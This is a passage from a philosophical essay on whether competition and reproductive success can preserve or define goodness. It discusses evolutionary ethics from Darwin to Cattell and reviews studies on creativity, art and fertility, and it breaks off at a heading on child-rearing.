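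Most of the six conditions hold in a country of a few million ordinary people. Farmers deal with the same neighbours for decades, gossip about them, and cannot work out every consequence of a theft. If families simply compete to leave descendants, Millidge's argument gives good reason to expect friendship and some rules of fairness to last. It gives much less reason if a planner rules the country, because someone with power over everyone does not need to bargain with them.

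### Hanson's appeal to the record

The economist Robin Hanson answers Alexander with history. Life has competed on Earth for about four billion years, and creatures with brains for at least half a billion. Hanson judges that the lives of those creatures, and of the hundred billion or so humans to date, have on average been worth living, so all that competition has not destroyed everything of value. He thinks Alexander vividly expresses a fear of total loss but gives no theory or evidence that it will happen. He also warns that a single authority strong enough to end competition might decay or destroy itself, with no rival to replace it. He expects competition to keep changing what people value, and can accept moderate changes.

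His claim about the average life is a judgement, not a measurement. A cod lays millions of eggs and almost all of its young soon die, so an average over half a billion years of animal life could be very different. Bostrom's observation selection effect also applies, but it explains only why there are intelligent observers. Joyless creatures could presumably study their past too, so the existence of love and music still has some weight as evidence. The record shows that competition can produce these goods and leave them in place for a long time, but it cannot show how likely they are to survive a change in conditions.

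Hanson's later essay *The Past and Future of Good and Evil* (2026) gives a darker account of the same history. Early humans developed norms against violence, bragging and factions, which allowed them to live in larger groups. But he argues that selection mostly favoured people who were good at getting round the norms. Humans became cleverer by pretending to serve the whole group while plotting with their allies. War was later the main driver of cultural evolution among farmers, as capitalism was in industrial societies. In both cases, norms changed to suit the stronger force.

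If Hanson is right, selection may preserve a show of virtue more reliably than virtue itself. But a reputation for fairness is worth faking only while other people reward fairness, so there would be little to gain from faking it if everyone were a hypocrite.

### Whether past usefulness will last

Darwin, Kropotkin and Millidge all argue from what helped living things in the past, but Darwin himself gives courage as an example of a virtue that has lost some of its usefulness. Early tribes could not do without it and ranked it above other qualities. In civilised countries, he observed, a good but timid man may be far more useful than a brave one, yet people instinctively honour the brave one more. Bostrom fears that humour and friendship could lose their usefulness too.

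Millidge replies that the advantages of cooperation are not unique to humans. Cooperation has evolved independently many times, and he thinks a society of AI systems might reinvent something like liberalism. But there may be many ways to get individuals to cooperate. Ants cooperate without, as far as anyone knows, having friends or a concept of justice.

Reproduction may also require only a limited amount of a good, and a society optimised purely for reproduction would supply no more than that. Parents may have to love their children to raise them well, but they could do so without loving an old friend who can no longer help them. Darwin's remarks about the helpless suggest, however, that people who feel sympathy for their children and comrades will feel it for others too. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether selection or an engineer could separate the useful part of sympathy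 from the rest. If so, the rest would be at risk.

### Kindness among equals

If people are kind because their neighbours can return a favour or an injury, they have less reason to be kind to anyone who can do neither. Darwin described tribes that condemned murder and robbery within the tribe but honoured them against strangers. He added that even the most civilised nations had only recently come to regard slavery as a crime. Humans have treated most other animals, which cannot form an alliance against them, far worse than each other. Cooperation can also make cruelty more effective. Kropotkin observed that success in war depends on how well the members of each side support one another. A country whose families competed to reproduce might therefore be warm towards relatives and neighbours but merciless to foreigners and the childless.

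Darwin and Kropotkin both thought that people's sympathy had widened. Darwin wrote that as tribes merged into nations, people would see by reasoning that they should extend their sympathy to fellow citizens they had never met. After that, only "an artificial barrier" would stop them from extending it to the rest of humanity. Kropotkin traced mutual aid from the clan to the nation and, at least as an ideal, to all mankind. But neither showed that sympathy this broad leads to more descendants. Darwin thought that kindness to animals arose incidentally, as people's sympathies became more tender, and then spread by teaching and example. Since it did not spread by selection, its survival would depend on people continuing to teach it.

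### Whether a working substitute would be friendship

Two traders who help each other through bad harvests for twenty years look like friends, even if each checks every morning whether the partnership still benefits him. But when one goes blind and can no longer return any help, the other leaves the same day. A friend would have stayed, and that loyalty is a large part of what people value in friendship. Companies also build reputations and keep agreements, but a world that contained only companies would have nobody to care about. Competing AI systems might likewise develop something that worked like affection without feeling anything.

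Defenders of the view can answer that evolution gave people real affection, even though it arose from competition. People cannot recalculate the value of each relationship every day, so they need attachments that hold without calculation. These attachments may also benefit them, since a partner who would stay with a blind man is a better partner. But this answer depends on the last of Millidge's conditions, limited computation, and he accepts that agents with enough computing power might cooperate without having values.

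In reply to critics, Millidge conceded that competition does not always or systematically produce goodness. He maintains that it can, depending on the circumstances, and that it did in human evolution. He thinks many kinds of competition may lead to cooperation, but that this cooperation might exclude humans or look little like what people now call good. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a harder version of the problem, in which good values are themselves a competitive disadvantage. For example, a people that refused to abandon its disabled children might always be at some disadvantage to a people willing to abandon theirs, however much both gained from cooperating.

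## The case that reproduction is itself the measure of good

Suppose that a people willing to abandon its disabled children eventually replaces a people that refuses. Most people would think the world had lost something precious. Someone who believes that reproduction is the measure of good would say that loyalty to those children was a mistake, because a practice is good only as far as it helps people leave descendants. The string quartet had no value to lose either. The imagined country might be miserable to live in, but on this view it would lack nothing that matters.

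Millidge defends competition on different grounds, arguing that it can preserve friendship, which he values. If reproduction is the measure of good, friendship is worth having only while it helps people reproduce.

Bostrom thinks few people would openly argue that fitter agents deserve the world's resources, but he suspects that related ideas, such as deference to a natural order, influence some people. Herbert Spencer, E. O. Wilson and Raymond Cattell came closer to the view than most writers on ethics. But each also relied on another standard, by which much of what the imagined country does would be wrong.

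### Spencer on evolved conduct

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), looked for a scientific basis for right and wrong because he thought religious commandments were losing their authority. He defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends, and ranked animals by how well they adjust their acts. A microscopic creature swims at random until it starves or is eaten. An elephant finds food from far away, defends itself with its tusks and sweeps off flies with a branch. Spencer argued that more evolved conduct supports more life, which he measured by how much an animal does as well as how long it lives, so he counted it against the oyster that it does far less in an hour than a cuttlefish, even if it lives longer.

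Spencer then argued that people already judge conduct this way. A good umbrella keeps off the rain, and a good mother meets the needs of her children. He held that conduct is good when it is relatively more evolved, and best when it promotes life in oneself, one's children and other people at once.

Spencer's view supports the imagined country less than it may seem to, because he did not favour large numbers of offspring. He took the cod's huge number of eggs as a sign of poorly evolved conduct. In his view, ideal parents have only as many children as the species needs, and all of them grow up fit for a full life. He also did not admire competition between families, such as that of a hawk, which can feed its brood only by killing small birds. He thought the highest conduct lets everyone live and raise children without hindering anyone else, and that it is possible only in permanently peaceful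 societies whose members help one another.

He also made the judgement of conduct depend on whether life is worth living. If it is not, people should condemn conduct that prolongs it. He claimed that optimists and pessimists both judge life's worth by whether it brings more pleasure than pain. To show that moral judgements rest on pleasure and pain, he argued that nobody would count theft as a crime if having a pocket picked filled the victim with joy by brightening his prospects. By this test, a country full of miserable people would be a failure however fast its population grew.

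### Wilson and the gene pool

The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed in *On Human Nature* (1978) that a new ethics should begin with the survival of the human gene pool, meaning all the genes in the human population. McGoodwin (1991), in *Edward O. Wilson*, a summary of the book, lists two more principles, keeping the pool diverse and recognising universal human rights. The summary adds that the search for values must go beyond calculations of genetic fitness.

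Preserving the gene pool is very different from multiplying one's own genes. After ten generations, a descendant carries only about a thousandth of a person's genes on average. Wilson concluded that individual lines of descent matter little, because sexual reproduction soon scatters them through the population. A stable population could keep the pool intact for ever, so his principle doesn't require couples to have large families, or planners to cut work such as astronomy that doesn't raise the birth rate.

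His argument for human rights gives them less protection. He thought people would insist on rights because they are mammals, who put themselves and their close relatives first and resent exploitation. In his view, this eventually makes inequality dangerous even to those who gain from it. Intelligent ants, he suggested, would think individual freedom evil. But if a planner could breed people to be as docile as ants, this reason for respecting their rights would disappear.

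Wilson also thought that people with a far better understanding of heredity might one day choose a "democratically contrived eugenics". The New Atlantis article *The Evolutionary Ethics of E. O. Wilson* rejects accusations that he was a racist but finds him naive about this idea. Eugenics flourished in the United States, a democracy, where state laws led to the sterilisation of tens of thousands of people during the twentieth century.

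### Cattell's Beyondism

The psychologist Raymond Cattell, who helped found the statistical study of personality, went much further. In *A New Morality from Science* (1973) he proposed a religion called Beyondism, which makes evolution the goal of human life. In *The Basic Logic of Beyondism* (2022), from his chapter summaries reposted on an admirer's website, Religion of Beyondism, he argues that utilitarians and other moralists choose their goals arbitrarily, whereas people can use science to derive one from what is happening in the universe.

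Cattell offers a "forced choice" argument for anyone who doubts that evolution is the right goal. Human beings may be too limited to know what they should aim at, and they can hope to find out only by evolving greater intelligence, so even a doubter should pursue evolution for now. But in this argument evolution is a means to knowledge, and wiser people might discover a better goal. The argument is also for greater intelligence, not a larger population, so a country that closed its observatories to raise more children would be moving in the wrong direction.

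Cattell made competition between groups the final test, because natural selection acts on groups as well as individuals and no individual can thrive in a group that fails. He thought this competition had produced altruism and self-sacrifice within groups, along with rules like those in the Ten Commandments. A Beyondist country might therefore treat the childless old man kindly. It might even keep the quartet, because Cattell believed the arts help people adjust to a complex culture, strengthen their loyalty to it and raise its standing among other groups.

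*The Moral Directives from the Beyondist Goal* (Religion of Beyondism, 2022) presents Cattell's claim that charity is a duty between individuals but an evil between groups. He reasons that if a successful nation gives its gains to a failing one, the failing nation no longer suffers for its bad habits or bad genes, which spoils the experiment. He argues that nations should instead diverge, culturally and genetically, until they form separate species.

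Cattell expected some groups to fail, and he coined the word "genthanasia" for phasing out a "moribund culture" through education and birth control, without anyone dying early. He distinguished this from genocide and called for great caution before letting any human group become extinct. Yet he thought the earth could not remain a museum of less successful peoples.

Cattell himself made eugenics part of Beyondism. When the American Psychological Foundation chose him for a lifetime achievement award in 1997, the historian Andrew Winston wrote in a letter, quoted in SPLC's *Raymond Cattell*, that Cattell's views on eugenics were his scientific views, not private opinions separate from his research. William Tucker, a psychologist whose book is the subject of Rutgers' *The Cattell Controversy*, accepts that Cattell did not want anyone killed, but says he shared the Nazis' assumption that some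 groups were genetically defective and should die out. Milite, in *Cattell, Raymond Bernard*, reports Cattell's reply that he detested racism and had only ever advocated voluntary eugenics. But eugenics is not voluntary for a nation whose neighbours let it starve to avoid spoiling an experiment.

The experiment would also be a poor test of morality, because a just country with bad harvests may fail while a cruel one with oil survives. Cattell knew this, and another of the summaries on Religion of Beyondism (2022) proposes removing the influence of natural resources statistically. He also required more than survival. Oysters and opossums have lasted for a very long time with little change, so he added the ability to cope with a wide range of environments. He would have had no reason to add this if reproduction were his measure of good.

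### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume observed that writers on morality often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. No set of factual statements seems to entail a moral conclusion. The New Atlantis applies this to racism, which may have evolved because it once helped people survive. Even if it did, it does not follow that racism is good.

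Hume's point shows that Cattell's argument is missing a premise. That the universe evolves doesn't show that people should help it along, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't show that anyone should die sooner. But Hume's point doesn't prove that the missing premise is false. A defender could offer it as a basic moral principle that leaving more descendants is better. Utilitarians have to do something similar when they say that happiness is good. The question is then whether the principle is believable.

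G. E. Moore found the same gap in Spencer. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he complains that Spencer spends two chapters showing that some conduct is more evolved, then claims to have shown that it is morally better. Spencer never argued for that step, and Moore suspected him of confusing the two ideas.

Moore recognised that Spencer's appeal to pleasure was a different theory, but thought Spencer had not made up his mind between them. Spencer wrote as if conduct is better whenever it produces more life, as long as life contains more pleasure than pain. Suppose a valley can support either 1,000 people with a surplus of 50 units of pleasure each, or 40,000 people with a surplus of 1 each. The small population has 50,000 units in total and the large one 40,000, so the small one is better if pleasure is the only good. The large one is better if more life is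 always better as long as it is pleasant on balance. Anyone who uses Spencer to defend a crowded, barely happy country must therefore give up the idea that pleasure is the only good.

*Principia Ethica* also contains a more general argument. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people can sensibly ask that, and they can also sensibly ask whether it is good to have more descendants. Moore concluded that "good" means neither "more evolved" nor "having more descendants".

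The open-question argument works against a claim about what the word "good" means. It is weaker against the claim that goodness turned out to be reproductive success, as water turned out to be H₂O. Before modern chemistry, people could sensibly ask whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, and the answer was still yes. But chemists had evidence for that answer, because water's composition explains how it behaves. Reproductive success would similarly have to explain why kindness is good and torture is bad. It does this badly, since it would make cruelty good whenever cruelty led to more descendants.

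### Huxley, Williams and the plague

T. H. Huxley, Kropotkin's opponent, defended Darwin's theory in public for decades but did not think people could learn from it how to live. In his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893), he argued that a society makes moral progress by combating what he called the cosmic process, the struggle in which the fittest survive. Evolution produced both the thief and the philanthropist, so a person who follows nature could imitate either. Huxley also argued that "fittest" does not mean "best", because if the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest living things there might be lichens and microscopic algae.

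Huxley later compared society to a garden. A gardener pulls up weeds, shelters delicate plants from frost and limits how many grow in each bed, and the garden would soon return to its wild state if this work stopped. Critics answered that gardeners are part of nature too, and Huxley himself admitted that moral feelings had evolved. If so, evolution can hardly be opposed to morality in every respect. But this objection doesn't refute his main point, because if evolution produced both the gardener and the weeds, nobody can decide which to keep just by knowing that something evolved.

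The evolutionary biologist George Williams argued in a 1988 essay that natural selection systematically rewards selfishness. He considered this worse than the indifference to morality that Huxley had mostly described in nature. One of his examples is infanticide among langur monkeys. When a male takes over a group, he often kills infants that other males have fathered. The mothers then become fertile again sooner, and he can father their next infants. Williams regarded even animals' generosity towards relatives as a form of nepotism.

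Natural selection has no intentions, so it can't literally be wicked, and Darwin and Kropotkin had shown that it can also favour sympathy. Williams's examples will not persuade someone already prepared to call the langur's behaviour good, but they show how much that person has to accept. On the competition reading, a stepfather who killed his wife's infant to have one of his own would have acted well, as long as he was not caught and had more descendants as a result.

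Bostrom gives the example of a new disease that kills every mammal on earth. The disease would have proved fitter than the mammals, but hardly anyone would call that outcome good.

A defender might answer that only human reproduction counts, but that claim needs a reason. If the reason is that human beings can love, think and enjoy their lives, then those things matter as well as reproduction. Without a reason, the principle looks like loyalty to one's own species. Cattell could exclude the plague on the grounds that a germ can live only in a narrow range of conditions, but then his standard would not be survival alone.

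The plague shows only that reproductive success is not enough to make an outcome good, though it might still be part of what makes human life good. A comparison between two human societies is more revealing. Suppose two countries last equally long and have the same number of people in every generation. In one, people have friends, make music and get a fair hearing in court. In the other, they do none of this and instead work on projects that do not affect anyone's survival. If reproduction is the only measure of good, neither country is better, so anyone who prefers the first, even slightly, is using another measure.

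### Richards's defence

Perhaps the best reply on behalf of evolutionary ethics is *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics* (1986), by the historian of science Robert Richards. He argued that selection has disposed people to act for the good of their community, partly because communities of such people did better than others. Acting from that motive, he held, is what people mean by acting morally. He concluded that human beings, given how they are made, ought to promote the good of their community.

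Richards accepted that he was moving from facts to an "ought", but denied that this was always a mistake. People say that thunder ought to follow a flash of lightning because of what they know about storms. Similarly, he thought, someone with the evolved human disposition ought to help the community. He added that every moral theory eventually reaches principles it cannot prove, and that philosophers test those principles against the judgements of people they already consider moral. He concluded that evolutionary ethics is in no worse a position than its rivals.

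The comparison with thunder fails because "ought" there expresses an expectation, and nobody has done wrong if the thunder never comes. If the comparison held, a man with an inherited taste for violence ought to start a fight. Richards could reply that violence is not moral because it doesn't serve the community. But that reply relies on what "moral" means, and would be just as good if people's dispositions came from a god or an engineer.

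Richards's other point is stronger. If every theory needs a starting principle, nobody can dismiss evolutionary ethics merely for having one. But his principle is the good of the community, not its size. His argument would not require him to approve of a government that raised the birth rate by making all its citizens poorer and more frightened. It therefore supports virtue and justice more than it supports a society optimised purely for reproduction, which might discard them.

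In the same year, Wilson and the philosopher Michael Ruse replied differently, arguing that the evolved brain supplies moral premises in the form of feelings of right and wrong strong enough to support an ethical code. The New Atlantis objects that evolution also produced greed and hatred, and that the strength of a feeling does not show whether to obey it. Wilson and Ruse also held that objective right and wrong is an illusion produced by people's genes. Whether beliefs with that origin could still be true is a separate question. But this position cannot help someone who thinks reproduction is the true measure of good, because it makes an objective duty to reproduce an illusion too.

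Evolution is still relevant to ethics. Pope argues in *E. O. Wilson as Moralist* that Wilson did not account for the full complexity of moral conduct, but that moral theorists ignore his findings about human nature at their peril. A moral code that nobody could follow, or whose followers all died out, would be of little use.

### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson makes a more modest claim of this kind in recent essays on cultural drift, such as *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024). He argues that cultures used to be numerous and small, and that famine, disease and war regularly eliminated those with harmful customs. Now, he says, much of the world shares one culture, few societies fail outright, and values change quickly, so selection can no longer correct mistakes. He regards low birth rates as the main symptom and thinks high-fertility groups may eventually replace the mainstream.

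This is a prediction, and it can be true whatever the measure of good is. If women in a country average 1.6 children, rather than the 2.1 needed for replacement, each generation is about three quarters the size of the one before. After ten generations, a country of five million would have about 330,000 people. If its people are the only ones who love string quartets, that music is in danger too. Anyone who values a way of life therefore has a reason to want enough people to carry it on.

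The people who follow a way of life need not all be born into it. Benedictine monks have kept up theirs for almost 1,500 years without having children, because other people's sons join them. But this exception depends on other people having children, and the whole world cannot recruit from elsewhere.

Hanson goes beyond prediction when he treats drift as a problem to solve and looks for ways to make culture adaptive again. To do that, he must judge that the present civilisation, or something descended from it, is worth saving. He also tends to trust values that have survived long selection more than recent ones. A custom's survival is some evidence that it doesn't destroy the people who follow it, but poor evidence that it is good, since slavery lasted for thousands of years.

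A culture that treats adaptiveness as a constraint also has to do much less than the imagined country does. It must replace its members and perhaps defend itself against faster-growing neighbours. Once it has done so, the constraint gives it no reason to dismiss another astronomer for the sake of a few more births.

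## Does creativity cost offspring or win them?

Bostrom and Alexander assume that making art reduces the number of children people have. Researchers have counted the partners and children of artists, musicians and woodcarvers, which gives some evidence on whether this is true. But even if creative people do have fewer children, later generations will be born less creative only if genes are part of the reason.

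### How to tell whether selection removes a trait

Suppose one mother scores 1 on a test of creativity and has three children, while another scores 3 and has one child. The mothers' average score is 2, but it falls to 1.5 if we count each mother once per child. The difference of −0.5 is the selection differential. It equals the covariance between the mothers' scores and their relative fitness, which is a person's number of children divided by the average number. The covariance is negative when people with higher scores tend to have fewer children.

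The Robertson–Price identity uses the same arithmetic for genes. Under this identity, the expected change in a trait per generation from selection equals the trait's genetic covariance with relative fitness. This covariance includes only the part of a person's creativity that genes can carry to the next generation, not any part that comes from teachers, wealth or luck.

If the trait itself causes the differences in fitness, the identity reduces to the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*. Here *R* is the change per generation, *S* is the selection differential, and *h*² is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. Suppose creativity has a heritability of 0.4, and people one standard deviation above average have 5% fewer children than the average person, say 1.9 instead of 2. Then *S* is −0.05 standard deviations, and *R* = 0.4 ×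 −0.05 = −0.02. At that rate, average creativity falls by one standard deviation in 50 generations, or about 1,250 years.

As average creativity fell, the share of exceptionally creative people would shrink disproportionately. If creativity follows a bell curve, about one person in 44 is now at least two standard deviations above average. After 50 generations, only about one in 740 would be that creative, assuming that creativity's spread, heritability and reproductive disadvantage all stay the same.

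A trait can also be linked to having more offspring without the genes for it becoming more common. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The 'algebra of evolution'*, studied 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird, over 26 breeding seasons. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive their first four weeks out of the nest, and both weight and survival were partly heritable, but the researchers found no genetic covariance between the two. Nestlings that hatched at good times tended both to be heavier and to survive, so selection had no effect on the genes for weight. Similarly, creative people might have more children because rich families can afford both violin lessons and large households. In that case, the difference in offspring would not spread genes for creativity.

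### Art as courtship

In *The Mating Mind* (2000), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed that art, music and humour evolved as courtship displays, which is a reason to expect creativity to win offspring. On this theory, as Nettle and Clegg describe it in *Schizotypy, creativity and mating success in humans* (2005), people began making art as a costly display of their quality, which attracted mates as a peacock's tail does. *The Peacock Fallacy*, which disputes this account of visual art, lists creativity, concentration and dexterity among the abilities that art would advertise if the theory were right.

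The display is informative because learning it takes time away from having and raising children. Suppose that learning the violin leaves a quick, healthy man with 0.1 fewer children on average, and a slow or sickly man with 0.4 fewer. If violinists attract partners with whom they raise 0.2 more children, only the first man gains by learning. A listener can then infer that anyone who plays well is probably quick and healthy. Genes that help people learn the violin could spread even though playing it provides no food.

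Bostrom doubts that such displays would protect the arts in the future. Many of the most extravagant displays in nature are for winning mates, but uploads could reproduce by copying themselves, so they wouldn't need mates. People may also find ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources. A bank already trusts a customer's financial statements more than an expensive watch, and Bostrom imagines auditing firms that could inspect a mind directly. Finally, a display can use up a lot of resources without being worth anything for its own sake. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, rival Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth in public. Gang violence and military bravado can also be displays.

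The point about copying does not apply to a country of ordinary people, unless a planner assigns their partners. An easier way to prove a man's health and intelligence would matter in such a country. If a clinic could certify both in an afternoon, a woman who chose by certificate would get as good a father for her children as a woman who chose by musical skill, and he could spend his evenings on farm work instead of music. But the certificate would replace music only as evidence, so women who simply enjoyed music would go on choosing musicians until selection changed their tastes. The potlatch raises a different problem, because a country could be full of costly displays and have no music.

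### More partners, but not more children

Nettle and Clegg tested Miller's theory on 425 British adults, averaging about 40 years old. They recruited most from the general public and the rest through an art magazine, a poetry website and a directory of poets. Participants reported how seriously they wrote poetry or made visual art, and placed their number of partners since age 18 on an eight-step scale from none to more than twenty.

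In one study, serious and professional artists had more partners than hobbyists and people who made no art, and the pattern was similar for men and women. The link was weak. People one standard deviation higher in creative activity scored, on average, 0.15 standard deviations higher on the partner scale. The artists had no more children than anyone else. Because the participants volunteered and the study didn't measure the quality of their work, it is only a rough test even of the link with partners.

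In a population that uses contraception, having more partners does not necessarily mean having more children. Before contraception, a man with more partners would probably have had more children, so the British result is compatible with Miller's account of the past. But it is not evidence that art increases reproduction now.

In 2015, Miriam Mosing of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm and her colleagues published a much larger test, with more than 10,000 Swedish twins born between 1959 and 1985. According to Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All*, the twins reported their number of partners and their age at first intercourse, and a later survey recorded their number of children and tested how well they could distinguish pitches, melodies and rhythms. The researchers also asked about musical achievement. Musical twins did no better on most measures of mating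 success, and did worse on some.

Identical twins are genetically more alike than fraternal twins, so comparing them lets researchers estimate genetic covariance as well as the overall association. Mosing's team found that musical aptitude was moderately heritable but had no significant genetic correlation with mating success. This gives no reason, under the Robertson–Price identity, to think that selection is now making Swedes more musical through courtship.

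The one exception was that men with greater musical achievement had slightly more children. The correlation was 0.09, which Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues (2025) call very weak in *Testing the art as adaptation hypothesis through artistic practice and reproductive success*. But a weak correlation can matter over many generations. If men have 1.8 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2, a correlation of 0.09 implies a selection differential of 0.06 in favour of musical achievement, slightly larger than the one against creativity in the worked case. This selection would change the population only if the link were genetic. Some of the twins were also in their late twenties when they reported their number of children, and may have had more later.

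*How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction* points out that Mosing's team had to use the measures already in the twin surveys, most of which were not designed to test a theory of courtship. A low number of partners also may not count against the theory. *The sexual selection of creativity* discusses a version in which both sexes use music to attract a long-term partner. In that version, a successful musician might marry early and stay married, so the number of children would be a better test than the number of partners.

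In this version both sexes display and both choose, so they should be about equally musical. That also weakens another objection. *Sex Differences in Human Music Perception are Negligible* reports a test of musical ability in 360,009 men and 194,291 women from 208 countries, in which neither sex had a consistent advantage. The paper concludes that music is unlikely to have evolved through sexual selection, since men would then be expected to have evolved to be better performers. In addition, the test measured how well people hear music, which the person choosing a partner needs as much as the performer does.

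*How music-induced emotions affect sexual attraction* reports that some recent experiments suggest music increases attraction. These experiments cannot show whether the attraction leads to more children.

### Woodcarvers in Papua

Societies with large families are closer to the conditions in which art evolved. Sorokowski and colleagues interviewed 231 Asmat and Kamoro men in Indonesian Papua, who live partly by fishing, foraging and growing sago palms. Carving there takes years of practice and brings prestige, and any man with basic skill may learn it. The 101 carvers had an average of 4.45 children, compared with 3.64 for the 130 other men.

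After the researchers allowed for age, carvers still had about 0.6 more children. That would be an advantage of about 15%, larger than the 10% disadvantage in the earlier example of two competing types. But men have few more children after about 40, and when the researchers also allowed for this, the estimate fell to about 0.5 and was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers also measured conscientiousness and coordination, and tested creativity by asking each man to name as many uses for a stone as he could in 30 seconds. After taking these traits into account, they found that carvers had no more children than other men of the same age. But men who scored higher for creativity had more children, about 0.7 more for each extra use they named.

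These results have at least two explanations. Inventive, hard-working men may be both better providers and better carvers, in which case carving is a by-product and could disappear without reducing anyone's fertility. Alternatively, women may choose carvers because carving reveals those traits. Under either explanation, the link between carving and number of children would disappear once the researchers controlled for the traits. A survey at one point in time cannot distinguish the two explanations, and this one counted children born, not children who survived to have families of their own.

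Even the result for creativity is uncertain. Sorokowski and colleagues mention an earlier study of another society with natural fertility, in which people with more creative potential had fewer children.

### Artists' families in rich countries

Studies that use population registers avoid the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. Hellstrand, Nisén and Myrskylä (2024) used records of the whole Finnish population to compare women in 153 educational groups in *Educational field, economic uncertainty, and fertility decline in Finland in 2010–2019*. Women who had studied arts and humanities were among those with the lowest fertility in 2010, and their fertility fell by around 40% or more by 2019. Fertility fell by around 20% or less among women trained in health, welfare or education, who had the highest fertility in 2010.

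Hellstrand and colleagues also quote figures for Swedish women born in the late 1950s who had completed a shorter course of higher education. Midwives had 2.39 children on average, but women educated in the arts had 1.65. The average for all Swedish women with higher education was about 1.9, so the arts graduates had roughly 13% fewer children than that average.

This does not mean that creativity itself reduces fertility. Arts graduates often have low incomes and insecure work, while midwives usually have steady public-sector jobs. Hellstrand and colleagues found that unemployment, income and public employment together explained about a quarter of the fall in Finnish fertility. The gap might be much smaller in a country that paid painters as reliably as midwives. Women who want large families may also be more likely to choose midwifery. The registers recorded what women had studied, so an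 arts graduate who became an accountant still counted under the arts.

### Why education is a poor stand-in

Genetic studies come closer to what the Robertson–Price identity requires. *A genome-wide association study of occupational creativity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the genes of 67,848 British people in creative occupations with those of 57,955 people in routine ones, such as filing clerks. Variants more common in the creative group tended to go with having fewer children and a later first child.

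That is evidence of selection, but perhaps not against creativity as most people understand it. Li and colleagues counted senior managers as creative because their work requires new solutions to problems. Managers made up 63% of the creative group, and artists less than 10%. The genes linked to creative jobs also overlapped heavily with those linked to intelligence and education. When the researchers removed the overlap with education, several of the other genetic correlations disappeared.

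Evidence about education is much stronger. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, studied 409,629 British people using polygenic scores, which add up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait. People whose scores predicted more education and higher earnings had fewer children, as did their parents. The effects were small, and strongest among poorer and less educated people. The direction reversed among older parents.

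Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with economics. A woman who can earn more can afford more children, but she loses more pay for each year she spends caring for them. In their data the second effect usually outweighs the first, especially for poorer people and single parents. So selection against these genes depends partly on the labour market. If grandparents provided free childcare, or if well-paid work took fewer hours, the same abilities might increase fertility.

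Education is also a poor stand-in for creativity because it rewards patience and regular habits as well as imagination. In *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting*, Fieder and Huber (2026) found that, among 5,693 Americans, people with a genetic tendency to prefer immediate rewards had much lower genetic scores for education. Education also takes up years in which people might otherwise start a family. A gifted fiddler who leaves school at sixteen loses none of those years, so the effect of a long education on how many children people have is a poor guide to the effect of playing the fiddle.

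Selection on these genes has also changed direction. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. Over ten thousand years, the average genetic score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 standard deviations, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. The rise averaged about 0.002 standard deviations per generation, less than a tenth of the rate in the worked case. In twentieth-century Iceland, selection was lowering the same score.

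Nobody went to school for most of those ten thousand years, so selection must have favoured something else that the same genes affect. Akbari and colleagues note that many of the variants also reduce traits linked to type 2 diabetes, so some of the selection may have acted on how people's bodies processed food.

They also found that the genetic score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74 standard deviations over the same period. Li and colleagues found that creative occupations share some of their genetic basis with schizophrenia, and that the overlap is larger for artists than for managers. Selection against schizophrenia could therefore have made people less artistic, while selection for whatever raised the education score could have made them more so, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

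Even when selection on a trait is clear, other causes can outweigh it. In the modern period selection has strongly favoured women who have children early, yet *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) notes that the age at first birth in Europe and the United States rose markedly in the late twentieth century. A country could likewise become more creative for several generations through better teaching, even while genes associated with creativity became slightly less common.

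### Invention and art

Creative people can also help other people raise more children. Li and colleagues mention a study suggesting that genetic variants related to creativity may partly explain why *Homo sapiens* outlasted the Neanderthals. If so, creativity may have helped human groups even when it didn't benefit a creative person's own family.

Suppose a woman spends years designing a better grain store and has one child fewer, but her design lets her village of 500 raise 50 more children. A planner trying to maximise the number of children would support her work. Selection within the village would not favour inventiveness, because her neighbours can copy the store and gain as much as she does without having fewer children. Inventive people would become more common only if something made up for the children they didn't have. Her neighbours might give her enough grain to raise two more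 children, or villages with inventors might grow fast enough to replace villages without them.

This argument favours useful creativity over art, because art does not keep grain dry. Art may help a group in other ways, since people who sing and dance together may cooperate better. Sorokowski and colleagues say the evidence for this social function is strongest for music and dance. A country devoted to reproduction might therefore keep harvest songs but drop music that only a few people want to hear. It would also need fewer inventors than farmers, because one good design can serve every village.

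Selection for inventors might preserve artistic talent by accident. Li and colleagues estimated a genetic correlation of 0.77 between working in an artistic occupation and working in a scientific one. If the same genes incline people towards both, a population that kept producing engineers would also keep producing potential composers. Part of the correlation may reflect education, since artists and scientists both tend to have more schooling than clerical workers. Because the correlation is below 1, selection could still separate the two abilities to some extent over many generations.

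But talented people need time to produce music. On the planner reading, the government could leave everyone's talent intact and assign the potential composers to drainage and crop storage. Competition could have the same result without orders if families whose gifted children spent their evenings on paid work raised more grandchildren than families whose gifted children spent them on music.

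## Can children be raised without love?

Raising a child takes a lot of time, and affection seems to add to it. Parents sit up all night with a feverish baby who would probably recover anyway, or spend years nursing one sickly child when they could have had another. A planner who wanted as many descendants as possible might put infants in large nurseries, where one nurse could feed fifteen of them, and send the parents back to the fields. Whether this would work depends on what children need to grow up and raise children of their own.

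### What a child costs

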